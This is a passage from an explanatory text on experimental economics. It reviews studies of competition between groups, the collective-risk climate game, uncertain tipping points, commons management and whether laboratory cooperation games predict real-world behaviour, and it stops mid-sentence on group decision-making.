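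There is also some evidence that rivalry changes how people feel. The Finnish students saw their group members more as collaborators when their group was competing, and more as competitors when it was not. On a scale of 0 to 100, their anger at members who gave less than they did was 14 points higher with competition, and their guilt about earning more than the others was 5 points higher. They reported these feelings only after both games, so they may partly have been explaining their own choices to themselves. The third experiment that Bornstein and Erev review provides more direct evidence that at least part of the rise in cooperation came from motivation rather than the change in payoffs.

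That motivation may not last. One experiment ran 40 rounds each of a competition between two groups and a single-group prisoner's dilemma with the same structure. Players cooperated more in the competition at first, but the difference disappeared as they gained experience. If team spirit caused the early difference, it faded as players repeatedly saw that contributing cost them money.

How a group shares its winnings also affects how much its members give. In a 2006 experiment, Anna Gunnthorsdottir and Amnon Rapoport compared equal shares with shares proportional to each member's contribution. Competition substantially reduced free-riding, and contributions were considerably higher under proportional shares, as theory predicts, because a member who contributes nothing gets nothing from a proportional split.

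### When contributions only improve the chance of winning

Now suppose two groups of four compete for a prize, and their spending produces nothing else. Each member of the winning group gets 100 tokens, including any member who spent nothing. The contest works like a raffle in which every token buys a ticket, so a group's chance of winning is its share of all the tickets. If one group buys G tickets, the other buys H, and a member spends v tokens herself, she can expect to gain:

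expected gain = 100 × G/(G + H) − v

If a member buys one more ticket, her group's chance of winning rises by about H/(G + H)², where G is the number of tickets her group has and H is the number the other group has. A selfish member keeps buying as long as this increase, multiplied by her own prize of 100, is more than the one token a ticket costs. If both groups buy the same number of tickets, she stops when her group has 25. If the group's four members share the cost equally, each spends 6.25 tokens and expects to gain 50 − 6.25 = 43.75.

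A loyal member values her three teammates' prizes as well as her own, so a better chance of winning is worth four times as much to her. If everyone in both groups does this, each group buys 100 tickets. Each member then spends 25 tokens and expects to gain only 25, because the groups still have an even chance of winning.

| Members of group A | Members of group B | Spending per member (A, B) | Expected gain per member (A, B) |
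|---|---|---|---|
| Spend nothing | Spend nothing | 0, 0 | 50, 50 |
| Selfish | Selfish | 6.25, 6.25 | 43.75, 43.75 |
| Loyal | Selfish | 16, 4 | 64, 16 |
| Loyal | Loyal | 25, 25 | 25, 25 |

A group does better if its members are loyal, whether the other group is loyal or selfish. Loyalty raises each member's expected gain from 43.75 to 64 against selfish rivals, and from 16 to 25 against loyal ones. But when both groups are loyal, each member expects to gain only 25, compared with 43.75 when both are selfish. The two groups are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma with each other, in which cooperating within a group amounts to defecting against the other group.

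Free-riding therefore protects players in this contest, and the decline in contributions that does so much harm in a public goods game would help them. Two groups can stop wasting money because each responds to the other's restraint with its own, or simply because their members get tired of paying.

Sharing the prize in proportion to spending encourages contributions in useful competitions but makes wasteful ones much worse. If the winners divided their 400 tokens this way, each player would in effect compete against the other seven for a single prize. In equilibrium, even selfish players would each spend 43.75 tokens and expect to gain only 6.25.

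The two kinds of competition differ in what a contribution creates. Prizes and transfers between groups do not add to the total. Each token contributed in the Finnish experiment created two, a net gain of one for all participants together, while each token spent in the raffle creates nothing and is a net loss of one. Many real competitions lie in between. A research race, for example, may produce both knowledge that is useful to everyone and work that only duplicates a rival's.

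### How much people spend on beating a rival group

Heine and Strobel ran this contest at Maastricht University. The groups and their rivals stayed the same for 15 rounds, and each player received 100 tokens a round to spend on tickets or keep. In other sessions, groups had no rival and played against 25 blank tickets. If the computer drew a blank, nobody got the prize, so a group that won took nothing from other players. In these sessions, a group as a whole did best if each member spent 18.75 tokens. The selfish equilibrium was 6.25 tokens each in both versions.

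In some sessions, players also received 50 tokens a round they could use to punish or reward members of their own group. Each token spent on punishment took one token from the target, and each token spent on rewards gave the target one. In all, 372 people took part. The table shows average spending on tickets, calculated from the totals Heine and Strobel report.

| What players could do to teammates | Tickets bought per player with a rival group | Tickets bought per player without one |
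|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.7 | 16.6 |
| Punish | 30.4 | 22.6 |
| Reward | 36.2 | 35.0 |
| Punish and reward | 54.6 | 35.1 |

When players could neither punish nor reward, those in groups without a rival spent close to the amount that was best for their group. Those in groups with a rival spent more than twice as much, well above the 25 tokens that even a player completely loyal to the group would have reason to spend. Concern for teammates can't explain all of this spending, so some players may have enjoyed winning, disliked losing to the other group or misjudged the odds.

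*Behavior in Group Contests* (Sheremeta, 2015), a review of experiments on contests between groups, concludes that most found significantly more spending than theory predicts. *Intergroup Conflict and Intra-group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game* (Abbink, Brandts and colleagues, 2010) compared groups with individuals who competed alone. Both spent more than the equilibrium amount, and groups spent substantially more than individuals, although theory predicts that both spend the same.

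### Punishment within competing groups

Abbink and colleagues also let some players punish members of their own group, which should make no difference if players are selfish. Groups that could punish spent even more on the conflict than groups that could not, by up to 60% according to Heine and Strobel. In an ordinary public goods game, a fine that makes a free-rider contribute helps the whole group. In this contest, it raises the group's chance of winning but lowers the rival group's by the same amount, and both groups may respond by spending more.

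Heine and Strobel did not find this effect. Their competing groups bought slightly fewer tickets when they could punish, a difference that could be due to chance. Players who were fined did not significantly change their spending in the next round. Players in Abbink and colleagues' experiment paid less to impose a given fine, which may explain the different results. Heine and Strobel's comparison also included only 15 pairs of groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

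Rewards worked better on the people who received them. In the competing groups, each token of reward led its recipient to spend about 0.2 tokens more on tickets in the next round. Players who could both punish and reward spent by far the most, an average of 54.6 tokens. An even chance of winning was worth only 50, so on average they lost money by competing. By raising spending on tickets, rewards helped to lower these players' total income, which was about 22% below that of players in the rest of the experiment, including the groups without a rival.

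Punishment looks more useful when contributions raise the group's total earnings. Mappes, Puurtinen and Sääksvuori (2011), in *Costly punishment prevails in intergroup conflict*, had players divide their money between themselves and a group account for 30 rounds. The researchers doubled the money in the account and divided it among the group's members. Members of groups that could punish earned more than their direct competitors in groups that could not. Players also became more willing to pay for punishment as competition intensified.

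This result offers one explanation for why people punish at all. Punishment often lowers the earnings of an isolated group, as in most of the 16 cities that Herrmann and colleagues studied. But punishment could still spread if punishing groups regularly beat groups that do not punish. The experiment shows that punishment can give a group an advantage over its rivals, but this does not mean that both groups become richer, because some of what the winners gained came from the losers.

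Rebers and Koopmans (2012), in *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, found that people in competing groups were more willing to punish defectors than people in a single group, but no more willing to punish cooperators. The extra punishment came entirely from players matching more closely what they expected their teammates to do. Rivalry may therefore affect punishment partly by changing what people expect of each other, and similar expectations underlie conditional cooperation.

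### Helping one's own group or harming the other

People who spend money on a contest may want to help their teammates, harm their rivals or both. In the raffle, every ticket helps teammates and harms rivals, so we cannot infer the motive from spending alone. *"In-group love" and "out-group hate" as motives for individual participation* (Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv, 2008) introduced a game that separates the two motives.

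Suppose there are two groups of three players, and a token is worth 2 to a player who keeps it. She can instead put it into either of two pools. A token in the first pool gives 1 to each member of her own group, including herself. A token in the second pool does the same and also takes 1 from each member of the other group.

| Use of one token | Effect on the player | Effect on her two teammates together | Effect on the three rivals together |
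|---|---|---|---|
| First pool | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| Second pool | −1 | +2 | −3 |

Both pools cost a player the same and help her teammates equally, so a player who only wants to help her group has no reason to choose the second pool. Choosing it shows she wants to make the other group poorer, or at least to increase her own group's lead.

Players put almost all their contributions into the first pool. Most of them wanted to help their group and avoided harming outsiders when they could. When a contest lets people help their group only by harming outsiders, they may do so without any hostility, so the harm can result from the rules of the contest rather than the players' feelings.

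The groups in such experiments usually have no history of conflict. In *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, Weisel and Böhm (2015) ran the game with football fans and supporters of political parties, who already had rivals. They also used a version in which players could help their own group with or without helping the other one. Research with these games suggests that people show hostility more readily by withholding help than by doing active harm, so a group may treat outsiders badly even if few of its members would choose to hurt them.

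In parochial cooperation, people give something up to benefit their own group but do not do the same for outsiders. This need not harm anyone, but in a contest it usually does. A 2014 meta-analysis by Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu found that people cooperate more with members of their own group than with outsiders, by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.32). This was mainly because people favoured insiders, and much less because they treated outsiders worse than strangers whose group was unknown.

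Aaldering, Ten Velden and colleagues (2018), in *Parochial cooperation in nested intergroup dilemmas is reduced when it harms out-groups*, studied people who belonged both to a small group and to a larger community that included another group. Participants cooperated less with their own group when doing so hurt the other one. Such concern for outsiders may not prevent conflict, however. Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2012) measured how cooperative people were in a prisoner's dilemma, then put them in a conflict between groups. They concluded that people spent on the conflict out of parochial altruism, a willingness to make sacrifices for their own group even at other people's expense. People who cooperate well within a group may therefore also help sustain its conflicts with other groups.

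Altruism and hostility to outsiders might have evolved together. Puurtinen and Mappes cite a 2007 study by Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles in which both traits developed alongside warfare. That study shows how this could have happened, but student experiments lasting a few hours can't show whether it did.

People sometimes care about free-riding in other groups as well as their own. In *The effect of punishment on cooperation in a multilevel public goods game* (2026), players divided their points among themselves, a local project and a global one over 20 periods, and could punish members of their own local group or another. They spent an average of 2.67 out of a possible 20 points a period on punishment, and punished insiders and outsiders about equally. Punishment increased cooperation. These groups shared a global project, so outsiders who gave little to it were free-riding on everyone.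 But in a pure contest, players would have no reason to want their rivals to contribute more.

### Talk within groups and talk between them

In Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv's game, players who could talk to their own group before choosing contributed more to the harmless pool but no more to the harmful one. Talk could strengthen cooperation without making the groups more aggressive because the harmless pool let players help their own group without hurting the other.

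Talk can do harm when groups compete. In 2012 Timothy Cason, Roman Sheremeta and Jingjing Zhang published an experiment in which two groups competed and each group's strength depended on its least active member. Talk within groups helped members coordinate, which made the competition more aggressive and lowered earnings. Talk between the rival groups made the competition less destructive and raised earnings. In the commons games of Ostrom and her colleagues, the people who talked were also the people whom overuse harmed, so any agreement that helped the group helped everyone in the game. In a contest, group members who talk only among themselves can reach an agreement that benefits them at the other group's expense.

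An agreement between rival groups is also harder to keep than one inside a group. Suppose the two groups in the raffle promise to buy no tickets, so that each has an even chance of winning. If one member secretly buys a ticket, her group is certain to win. She spends 1 token and raises the expected prize of everyone in her group, herself included, from 50 to 100. One cheat in Ostrom's 10-token game reduced the group's yield by only about 2%, but one cheat in the raffle can win the whole prize for her group. An agreement to spend nothing therefore depends on all eight players keeping their promise.

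## Does the threat of a shared disaster make groups hold back?

A disaster that would hit everyone gives all players a reason to prevent it, unlike a contest, where one group's loss is the other's gain. In experiments, groups often do enough to avoid a shared loss if they know exactly how much is needed, but they do much worse when they have to guess.

### The collective-risk game

The biologist Manfred Milinski and his colleagues introduced the best-known version of this problem in 2008. Six players each receive €40. In each of ten rounds, they pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, which must hold €120 by the end. If it does, players keep whatever they have not paid. If it falls short, they lose that money too, with a probability they know from the start. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated the game with richer and poorer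 players, explains that the fund stood for efforts to prevent dangerous climate change. When a group reached the target, its payments went towards a newspaper advertisement on the subject.

Each player's fair share of the target is €20, or €2 a round. Milinski and his colleagues tested ten groups at each level of risk.

| Risk of losing everything if the target is missed | Money left after paying a fair share, if the target is met | Average money left after paying nothing, if the target is missed | Groups that met the target |
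|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

When the risk of disaster was 10%, players did better on average by gambling than by meeting the target, so the groups that missed it were not worse off on average for failing to cooperate. At 50%, the two options were worth the same. At 90%, players clearly had more to gain from meeting the target, but half the groups still missed it, most of them narrowly.

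### Why a known target helps

In the collective-risk game, unlike the public goods game, a player's best choice depends on what the others do. Suppose the risk is 90% and the other five players will pay €100 between them, leaving the group €20 short of the target. If the sixth player pays €20 of her €40, she keeps €20, but if she pays nothing, she keeps €4 on average. She would gain by paying any amount less than €36 to complete the target. But if the others pay nothing, she can't reach the target alone with her €40, so she does best to pay nothing too.

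Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, and everyone prefers the one in which the group succeeds. The players therefore have a coordination problem, in which each needs confidence that the others will pay. The economist Scott Barrett drew the same conclusion about a known climate threshold in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, where he writes that "nature herself enforces an agreement" to avoid catastrophe.

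The players still have to agree on who pays what. At a risk of 90%, any division of the €120 is an equilibrium if nobody pays more than €36, so each player may hold out in the hope that someone else will cover the gap. At 50%, nobody gains by paying more than €20, so only the fair division is an equilibrium. At 10%, the limit is €4, and no division of the €120 is an equilibrium.

### Rich players, poor players and pledges

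In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) ran the game with 240 students in Magdeburg and a 50% risk of disaster. The computer made everyone's payments in the first three rounds. In equal groups, it took a total of €6 from each player. In unequal groups, it took €12 from each of three "poor" players and nothing from three "rich" ones, leaving the poor with €28 each and the rich with €40. Every group then had €36 in its fund and seven rounds to raise the other €84. In half the groups, players twice made non-binding announcements of how much they planned to pay.

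| | Groups that met the target without pledges | Groups that met the target with pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal players | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The equal groups without pledges did better than Milinski's groups at the same risk, perhaps because the computer had already spent some of their money. A player who stopped paying after the third round would keep €17 on average if the group failed, compared with €20 if everyone paid a fair share and the group succeeded.

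In the unequal groups, splitting the remaining €84 equally would have cost each player €14. A rich player would have finished with €26, compared with an expected €20 from gambling, while a poor player would have finished with €14, the same as the expected amount from gambling. The poor therefore had a reason to pay only if the rich paid more. In the groups that succeeded, the rich did pay more, and by the end rich and poor players had each paid about €20. In the groups that failed, the rich had paid an average of €12.83 and the poor €18.17.

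Rich players in successful groups also gave more in the first round in which they chose their own contributions, €3.17 compared with €2.06 in failing groups. Tavoni and colleagues conclude that early leadership by the rich was decisive. The timing is consistent with that conclusion, but the researchers did not assign how much the rich players gave, and a rich player may have given more because she already expected her group to succeed.

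Players largely did what they had announced. In their second set of pledges, groups promised an average of €29.60 for the last three rounds in one treatment and paid €30. In the other, they promised €32.60 and paid €31.80. Exchanging numbers made no difference in Bochet, Page and Putterman's public goods game, but it is more useful when players want to pay as long as others will. With ten groups in each treatment, even the rise from two successes to six could be due to chance.

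### When nobody knows how much is enough

The threshold is the amount a group must contribute to avoid the disaster. In a 2012 experiment, Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found that cooperation survived when players were unsure how much they would lose by missing the threshold, but collapsed when they were unsure how high it was. Uncertainty about the loss does not remove the coordination problem, since a player who judges by averages treats an uncertain loss like a certain loss of the average size.

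Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down. They put 500 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips for the group at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost €15. The threshold was either 150 or a number that the computer drew afterwards from a range centred on 150.

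Consider a group that has bought just enough chips to be safe whatever number comes up. A member who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 and gives up 5 cents, a net gain of 95 cents. She also makes disaster slightly more likely. If the range is w chips wide, the probability rises by 1/w, which costs her an average of €15/w. Holding back pays if:

15/w < 0.95, or w > 15.8

Theory therefore predicts that groups can stay safe when the range is 10 chips wide but not when it is 20.

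| Possible thresholds | Average loss to a player from holding back one chip | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.00 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding disaster. With a range of 140 to 160, every group suffered one.

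Buying enough chips was best for the group even at the widest range. Each expensive chip cost €1 and was worth €2 to the ten members together, counting both the lower risk and the 5-cent returns. But it was worth only 20 cents to the buyer, so the players were back in a prisoner's dilemma. They did not behave quite as selfishly as the theory predicts, since many bought the ten cheap chips.

Before buying, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged an amount of her own. When the threshold was known, proposals, pledges and purchases were all close to what the group needed. When it was very uncertain, players tended to pledge less than their proposals called for and then buy less than they had pledged. In a questionnaire, they said they chose their proposals and pledges mainly to get others to contribute. Pledges were thus fairly reliable when players had an interest in keeping them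 and nearly useless otherwise.

### Warnings that arrive halfway

Players in that experiment bought their chips only once, so they could not see whether others were keeping their word. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) used ten rounds in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Their 240 participants played in groups of six with $40 each, and lost 90% of their remaining money if the group missed the threshold. They made proposals and pledges before rounds 1 and 6. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups received a surprise warning that narrowed the range.

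| What players knew about the threshold | Average total paid by the group | Groups that paid at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| Narrowed to $84 to $156 | $109 | 40% |
| Narrowed to $108 to $132 | $124 | 70% |

The $120 standard makes the groups in the second row look less cooperative than they were. When the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240, a group could expect to earn the most by paying about $107, because paying more reduced the risk too little to justify the cost. Selfish players would have paid about $11 in total. These groups paid $101, so they cooperated nearly as well as they could have, but because the threshold was uncertain, they still had less than an even chance of avoiding the loss.

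The precise warning led groups to pay significantly more in the second half of the game, while the vaguer one did not. With ten groups per treatment, the rise in success from 30% to 70% could still be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups with the precise warning paid the $132 needed to be completely safe, although this came to just $22 per member.

A warning may also reveal that the group has to do more than it thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell tested this in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* with 750 people online, in groups of five with 40 tokens each. When players knew that the threshold was 100 tokens, all 25 groups reached it. When they knew it was 150, only 64% did. Contributing a fair share left each player with 10 tokens at the higher threshold, instead of 20 at the lower one. That was still better than the 4 tokens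 left to a player who contributed nothing and whose group failed.

Only 28% of groups paid 150 tokens when the threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 200. Other groups began with a range of 50 to 150 and learned halfway through that the threshold was close to 150. They paid much more after the warning, but only 28 to 36% of them reached 150 in total. They had little time to catch up, since a group that had paid 50 tokens by the halfway point could reach 150 only if every member paid the maximum in all five remaining rounds.

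Hurlstone and colleagues note in their review of earlier experiments that people contributed more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when they faced none.

### Harvesting from a stock that can collapse

To study the same question with a shared resource, researchers in Stockholm gave 41 groups of three or four students a stock of 50 units, which they could harvest for money over an unknown number of periods. In about half the groups, the stock's growth changed gradually with its size. In the others, growth fell from 7 units a period to 1 if the stock dropped below 20, and did not fully recover until the stock was back to 25. To earn the most, a group in either condition had to take 25 units at first and 9 in each later period, which never brought the stock near the tipping point.

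Groups that faced a tipping point overused the resource less and earned more than groups that didn't. This was true even among groups that made and kept agreements, which earned about 86% of the possible maximum with the tipping point and about 67% without it. All the groups could talk face to face whenever they liked, but those with the tipping point reported reaching agreements more easily. The researchers argue that the threat made people talk more effectively. But players rated their discussions after the game, so those who had done well may have remembered them more favourably.

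Most of the remaining losses in the groups with the tipping point came from harvesting too little. *Avoiding catastrophic collapse in small-scale fisheries through inefficient cooperation* (2022) reports a similar experiment with fishers in Thailand. Groups that faced a possible sudden drop in the stock's growth were more likely to form cooperative agreements, though the researchers describe the cooperation as inefficient.

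### Can talk or sanctions make up for an unknown threshold?

The students in Stockholm knew where the tipping point was. In *Experimental evidence of common pool resource use in the presence of uncertainty*, Ahsanuzzaman, Palm-Forster and Suter (2022) tested whether communication helps when users don't know this. In groups of six, 318 students claimed tokens from a shared account. If a group's claims exceeded the threshold, the resource collapsed and everyone in the group got nothing for that round. Some groups knew that the threshold was 100, some knew that it was equally likely to be 50, 100 or 150, and some knew these three possible values but not the odds. In some rounds, players could exchange text messages for 90 seconds before making their claims.

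| What players knew | Collapses without chat | Collapses with chat | Total claims above 100 without chat | Total claims above 100 with chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold is 100 | 23% | 5% | 23% | 5% |
| Three values, equal odds | 62% | 45% | 73% | 35% |
| Three values, odds unknown | 55% | 36% | 64% | 30% |

Chat helped more than it appears from the collapse rates, because even perfect cooperation would leave a collapse rate of about 33%. If players care only about average earnings and each threshold is equally likely, a group should claim 100 tokens in total and accept a collapse whenever the threshold turns out to be 50, which happens a third of the time.

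Players had a strong incentive to claim more. If all six claim a sixth of 100 tokens, each earns about 11 on average. If one of them claims 50 tokens more, her average earnings double to 22 and everyone else's halve. Chat more than halved the share of groups that claimed over 100 tokens, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg's players had broken most of their pledges under wide uncertainty. Chat may have worked better because players could explain a plan and make promises, or because they met the same people again over eight rounds.

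Talk seems to work mainly on people who are already willing to cooperate. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a collective-risk experiment in which communication improved results but did not sway committed free-riders. It helped cooperative players keep contributing when their group had fallen behind.

Telling users the odds is a less reliable remedy. Ahsanuzzaman and colleagues found no significant difference in claims or earnings between players who knew the odds and players who didn't. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reviews similar experiments and cites mixed results on this point. According to *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015), the less certain people are about the size of a resource, the more they tend to overestimate it and take too much.

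The case for sanctions rests more on theory. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that when uncertainty is large, countries need some way to enforce climate agreements, citing the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Hurlstone and colleagues expect that groups will need punishment, rewards or concern for reputation to reach a demanding threshold. But neither team let players punish each other in its experiments.

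In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, a player who holds back an expensive chip when the range is 140 to 160 gains 95 cents and loses an average of 75, so a fine of just over 20 cents per missing chip would remove the temptation. With a range of 100 to 200, the fine would have to exceed 80 cents. Players could see what each member had contributed, so they would have known whom to fine. For complete safety at the widest range, they would also have had to agree that every member should buy all 20 chips, which only 2 of the 100 players did.

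## Do the results carry over to real commons, organisations and leaders?

The most direct way to test these games is to play them with people who already share a resource, and then inspect the resource. In a study published in 2010, Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld used the strategy method to identify conditional cooperators among 679 members of 49 groups that managed forests in Ethiopia. Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators managed their forests more successfully, partly because conditional cooperators spent more time on patrol, which takes up their own time but benefits everyone else.

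Cause and effect could run the other way, since people whose forest is thriving have more reason to trust each other. Some later evidence makes this less likely. In *The Interdependence of Formal Rules and Civic*, Rustagi studied the combined effect of formal rules and civic-minded users on Ethiopian forests. He found a benefit only in young broadleaf trees, which cattle eat, and not in conifers, which they avoid. Better soil or more rain would probably have helped both. Rustagi concludes that a forest needs both rules and users willing to enforce them.

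### A quota that nobody in the village chose

Rules without that local support can quickly become less effective. In *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out*, Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (1999) ran a game with 112 people in rural Colombia, where villagers depend on nearby forests for wood. Players in groups of eight each chose to spend between 0 and 8 months a year collecting firewood. They knew that more collecting would erode the soil and make the local water worse. The group did best if everyone spent one month, which earned each player 645 points a round. In the Nash equilibrium, everyone would spend six months and earn about 155.

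All 14 groups first played at least eight rounds without talk or rules, and averaged about 4.4 months. Then nine groups could talk for three minutes between rounds. The other five could not talk but faced a government quota of one month. Each player had a 1 in 16 chance of being inspected in any round, and an inspected player was fined 100 points for every month above the quota.

The average fine for an extra month was therefore only 6.25 points. If everyone else obeyed the quota, a second month of collecting earned a player about 43 points, so a selfish player would still break the rule. But the fines should have helped a little, because they moved the equilibrium from six months to five, which would have raised expected earnings by 73% compared with an unregulated equilibrium.

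The quota worked well at first. In the first three rounds, players spent an average of 2.6 months collecting wood and earned 537 points a round, up from 403 in the last three rounds before the quota. As they discovered how weak the enforcement was, the average time rose to 4.1 months and earnings fell to 366. Groups that could talk averaged 3.5 months, with no such decline, and ended up earning about 26% more than the groups with the quota.

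By the end, players under the quota collected about as much wood as before, even though they now had a private reason to collect less. Cardenas and colleagues call this crowding out, meaning that an outside rule weakens people's concern for one another. They measured that concern by how far each player's choice fell below the most profitable response to the others' choices, a gap that shrank from 3.5 months to 1.7. They also cite a study in which Swiss residents were about twice as willing to accept a nuclear waste site out of public spirit as for compensation.

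The evidence that the rule lost its effect is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. Over all the rounds with the quota, players earned more than they had before it, 449 points compared with 377. Earnings fell below the old level only in the last few rounds, and fines would account for about 20 of the 37 points lost. One of the five groups was earning 641 points a round at the end, while the other four averaged 296. No group continued without talk or a quota for comparison, so some of the decline might have happened anyway.

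Players in Ostrom's resource game who voted for fines rarely broke their agreements. These villagers had no say in the quota, but they also faced much weaker enforcement, so the comparison can't show how much the lack of a vote mattered.

### How communities punish people

The students in Fehr and Gächter's experiments paid to punish free-riders, but this does not show that such punishment sustains cooperation in real communities. In *Reciprocity* (2012), the philosopher Francesco Guala distinguishes two readings of the experiments. The narrow reading, which hardly anyone disputes, is that punishment games measure how people feel about free-riding. The wide reading is that the games reproduce how cooperation works outside the laboratory. Guala looked for evidence of the wide reading in anthropology and history, and found very little.

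The anthropologist Polly Wiessner recorded 171 episodes of punishment among the Ju/'hoansi, who traditionally live by hunting and gathering in southern Africa. Most of the punishment was verbal. About 8% of the episodes had bad consequences for the punishers, including damaged relationships, but none of those cases concerned free-riding or a failure to share. Physical confrontation occurred in 2% of all episodes and never caused a serious injury.

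Guala also retells an episode that Colin Turnbull recorded among the Mbuti of central Congo, who hunt by driving animals into a long line of nets. A man named Cephu secretly set his net in front of everyone else's and made the first kill. The others mocked him, and one of the leading men suggested he could leave if he thought himself too important for the group. The few families in Cephu's group could not hunt well alone, so he apologised. The rest of the camp then took his meat and ate it.

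This was a material punishment, but it differed from a laboratory fine in almost every way that affects how much a punishment harms the group. The whole group acted together, so no one had to face Cephu's anger alone. Nobody paid a fee to punish him, and the meat went to other families, whereas in most experiments the money taken from a free-rider disappears. Later that evening someone brought Cephu's family food.

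Larger communities have also used fines to pay for enforcement. The economist Marco Casari studied more than 200 villages in the Italian Alps that shared pastures, many of which adopted written charters between about 1200 and 1800. Villages appointed guards, who kept a third of every fine they imposed. The charters also made it hard to sell grazing rights or admit newcomers, so families expected to deal with each other for generations. Guards fined trespassers far more often than they fined fellow villagers. Small and remote villages, where people could presumably watch each other without much help, were less likely to have a charter.

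Guala concludes that lasting institutions coordinate punishment and make it less burdensome for those who punish, and that relying on individuals who each decide alone whom to punish would be risky. Experiments in which punished players could retaliate support this warning.

In a reply printed with Guala's article, Gächter argues that punishment should be hard to observe wherever it works. He returns to the fifty-round experiment in which punishment eventually raised earnings. Players took 14% of their opportunities to punish in the first half and 5% in the second. In the group with the median level of contributions, nobody punished anyone from round 19 onwards, and everyone contributed the full amount. An anthropologist who began observing that group in round 30 would have seen full cooperation but none of the punishment that had produced it.

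Herbert Gintis and Ernst Fehr similarly point out that most Americans never pay a penalty for tax evasion, yet few people doubt that the threat matters. They add that even coordinated punishment depends on individuals being willing to take part. Casari (2012), whose research Guala relies on, also disagrees with him in part, arguing in *Weak reciprocity alone cannot explain peer punishment* that field evidence is hard to interpret and that people's concern for others probably matters in the field too.

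These replies explain why punishment might be rare, but they don't fully answer Guala's argument about cost. In the cases anthropologists observed, punishers mostly gave up little or nothing. Gächter suggests studying what people expect would happen to them if they broke a rule, which would show whether the threat of punishment affects behaviour even when nobody is punished. The Ethiopian patrols are better evidence for Gächter's side than the rarity of punishment is, because people there gave up something to enforce a rule.

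### Does behaviour in a game predict behaviour outside it?

If games measure a lasting trait, people who are generous in the laboratory should also be generous elsewhere. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, tested this with 363 people in London. Each person played seven short games, including a public goods game. On another day, participants met a stranger as they left the laboratory with £30 in notes and coins. Depending on the session, he asked to borrow a phone, asked for help with some boxes, or asked for a donation to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory.

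The researchers compared eight decisions from the games with six measures of what people did outside them. Only one of the 48 correlations was statistically significant, fewer than the two or three expected by chance. But the experiment could have missed a weak relationship, because each situation had usable data from only 44 to 73 people. With samples that small, a correlation had to be at least 0.23 to 0.30 to be significant, and higher still for roles that only half of the people had played.

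Other studies have found a roughly similar, weak relationship. The version published in 2019 also combined the results of earlier research. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) reports that about 40% of the correlations in that research were significant and that the average was 0.14. A correlation of that size means that behaviour in a game explains about 2% of the variation in people's behaviour outside it.

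Wang and Navarro-Martinez then changed the game to make it more like the situation they wanted to predict. In the standard version, students in Barcelona decided how much of €5 to share with another student. Their choices correlated at 0.21 with what they later gave to a charity collector on campus. In the most realistic version, students earned the money through a dull typing task and then met a collector face to face outside the laboratory. The correlation rose to 0.65, and most of the increase appeared once students had to earn the money.

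However, none of the games predicted whether the same students would look into volunteering a few weeks later. Giving to the collector didn't predict it either, with a correlation of 0.02 among 366 people. Much of the problem is therefore the assumption that people have a general tendency to cooperate, since even two kinds of helpful behaviour outside the laboratory may be almost unrelated. Prediction was easier in the Ethiopian study because it compared whole groups, whose averages are steadier than one person's choice, and because its players knew each other and already shared a forest.

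Weak correlations make a game a poor way to pick out trustworthy people. They matter less for the main results on talk and punishment, which concern how a change in the rules affects a group. Talk could raise cooperation in a fishery even if a game could not predict which fishers would cooperate most. But these studies do not test whether it does, because their participants played each game only briefly and could neither talk to nor fine each other.

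The economists Steven Levitt and John List had raised several other doubts in 2007, including that people in a laboratory know researchers are watching and usually play for small sums. Larger sums don't seem to make people selfish, at least within the range that researchers can afford. That range is far below what is at stake in a decision that could ruin a business. Before the quota began, the Colombian villagers collected less wood than selfish players would have, even though they earned an average of 7,884 pesos, slightly more than a day's minimum wage. When Martin Kocher, Peter Martinsson and Martine Visser raised the stakes in a public goods game, neither contributions nor punishment changed significantly. In a 1999 study in Indonesia, Lisa Cameron had people divide sums worth up to three months of their usual spending. As the sums grew, offers hardly changed, but people became more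 willing to accept a given share.

### When a group makes the decision

Governments and companies rarely leave an important decision to one person. In contests between groups, each member usually chooses alone how much to spend, but a group can also act as a single player whose members must agree on one choice. Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues (2003), in *Beyond the Group Mind*, reviewed 130 comparisons of how groups treat other groups and how individuals treat other individuals when their interests partly conflict, and found that groups were generally more competitive. The researchers worked from the theory that groups are greedier than individuals and more afraid of being exploited.

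The difference was larger when:

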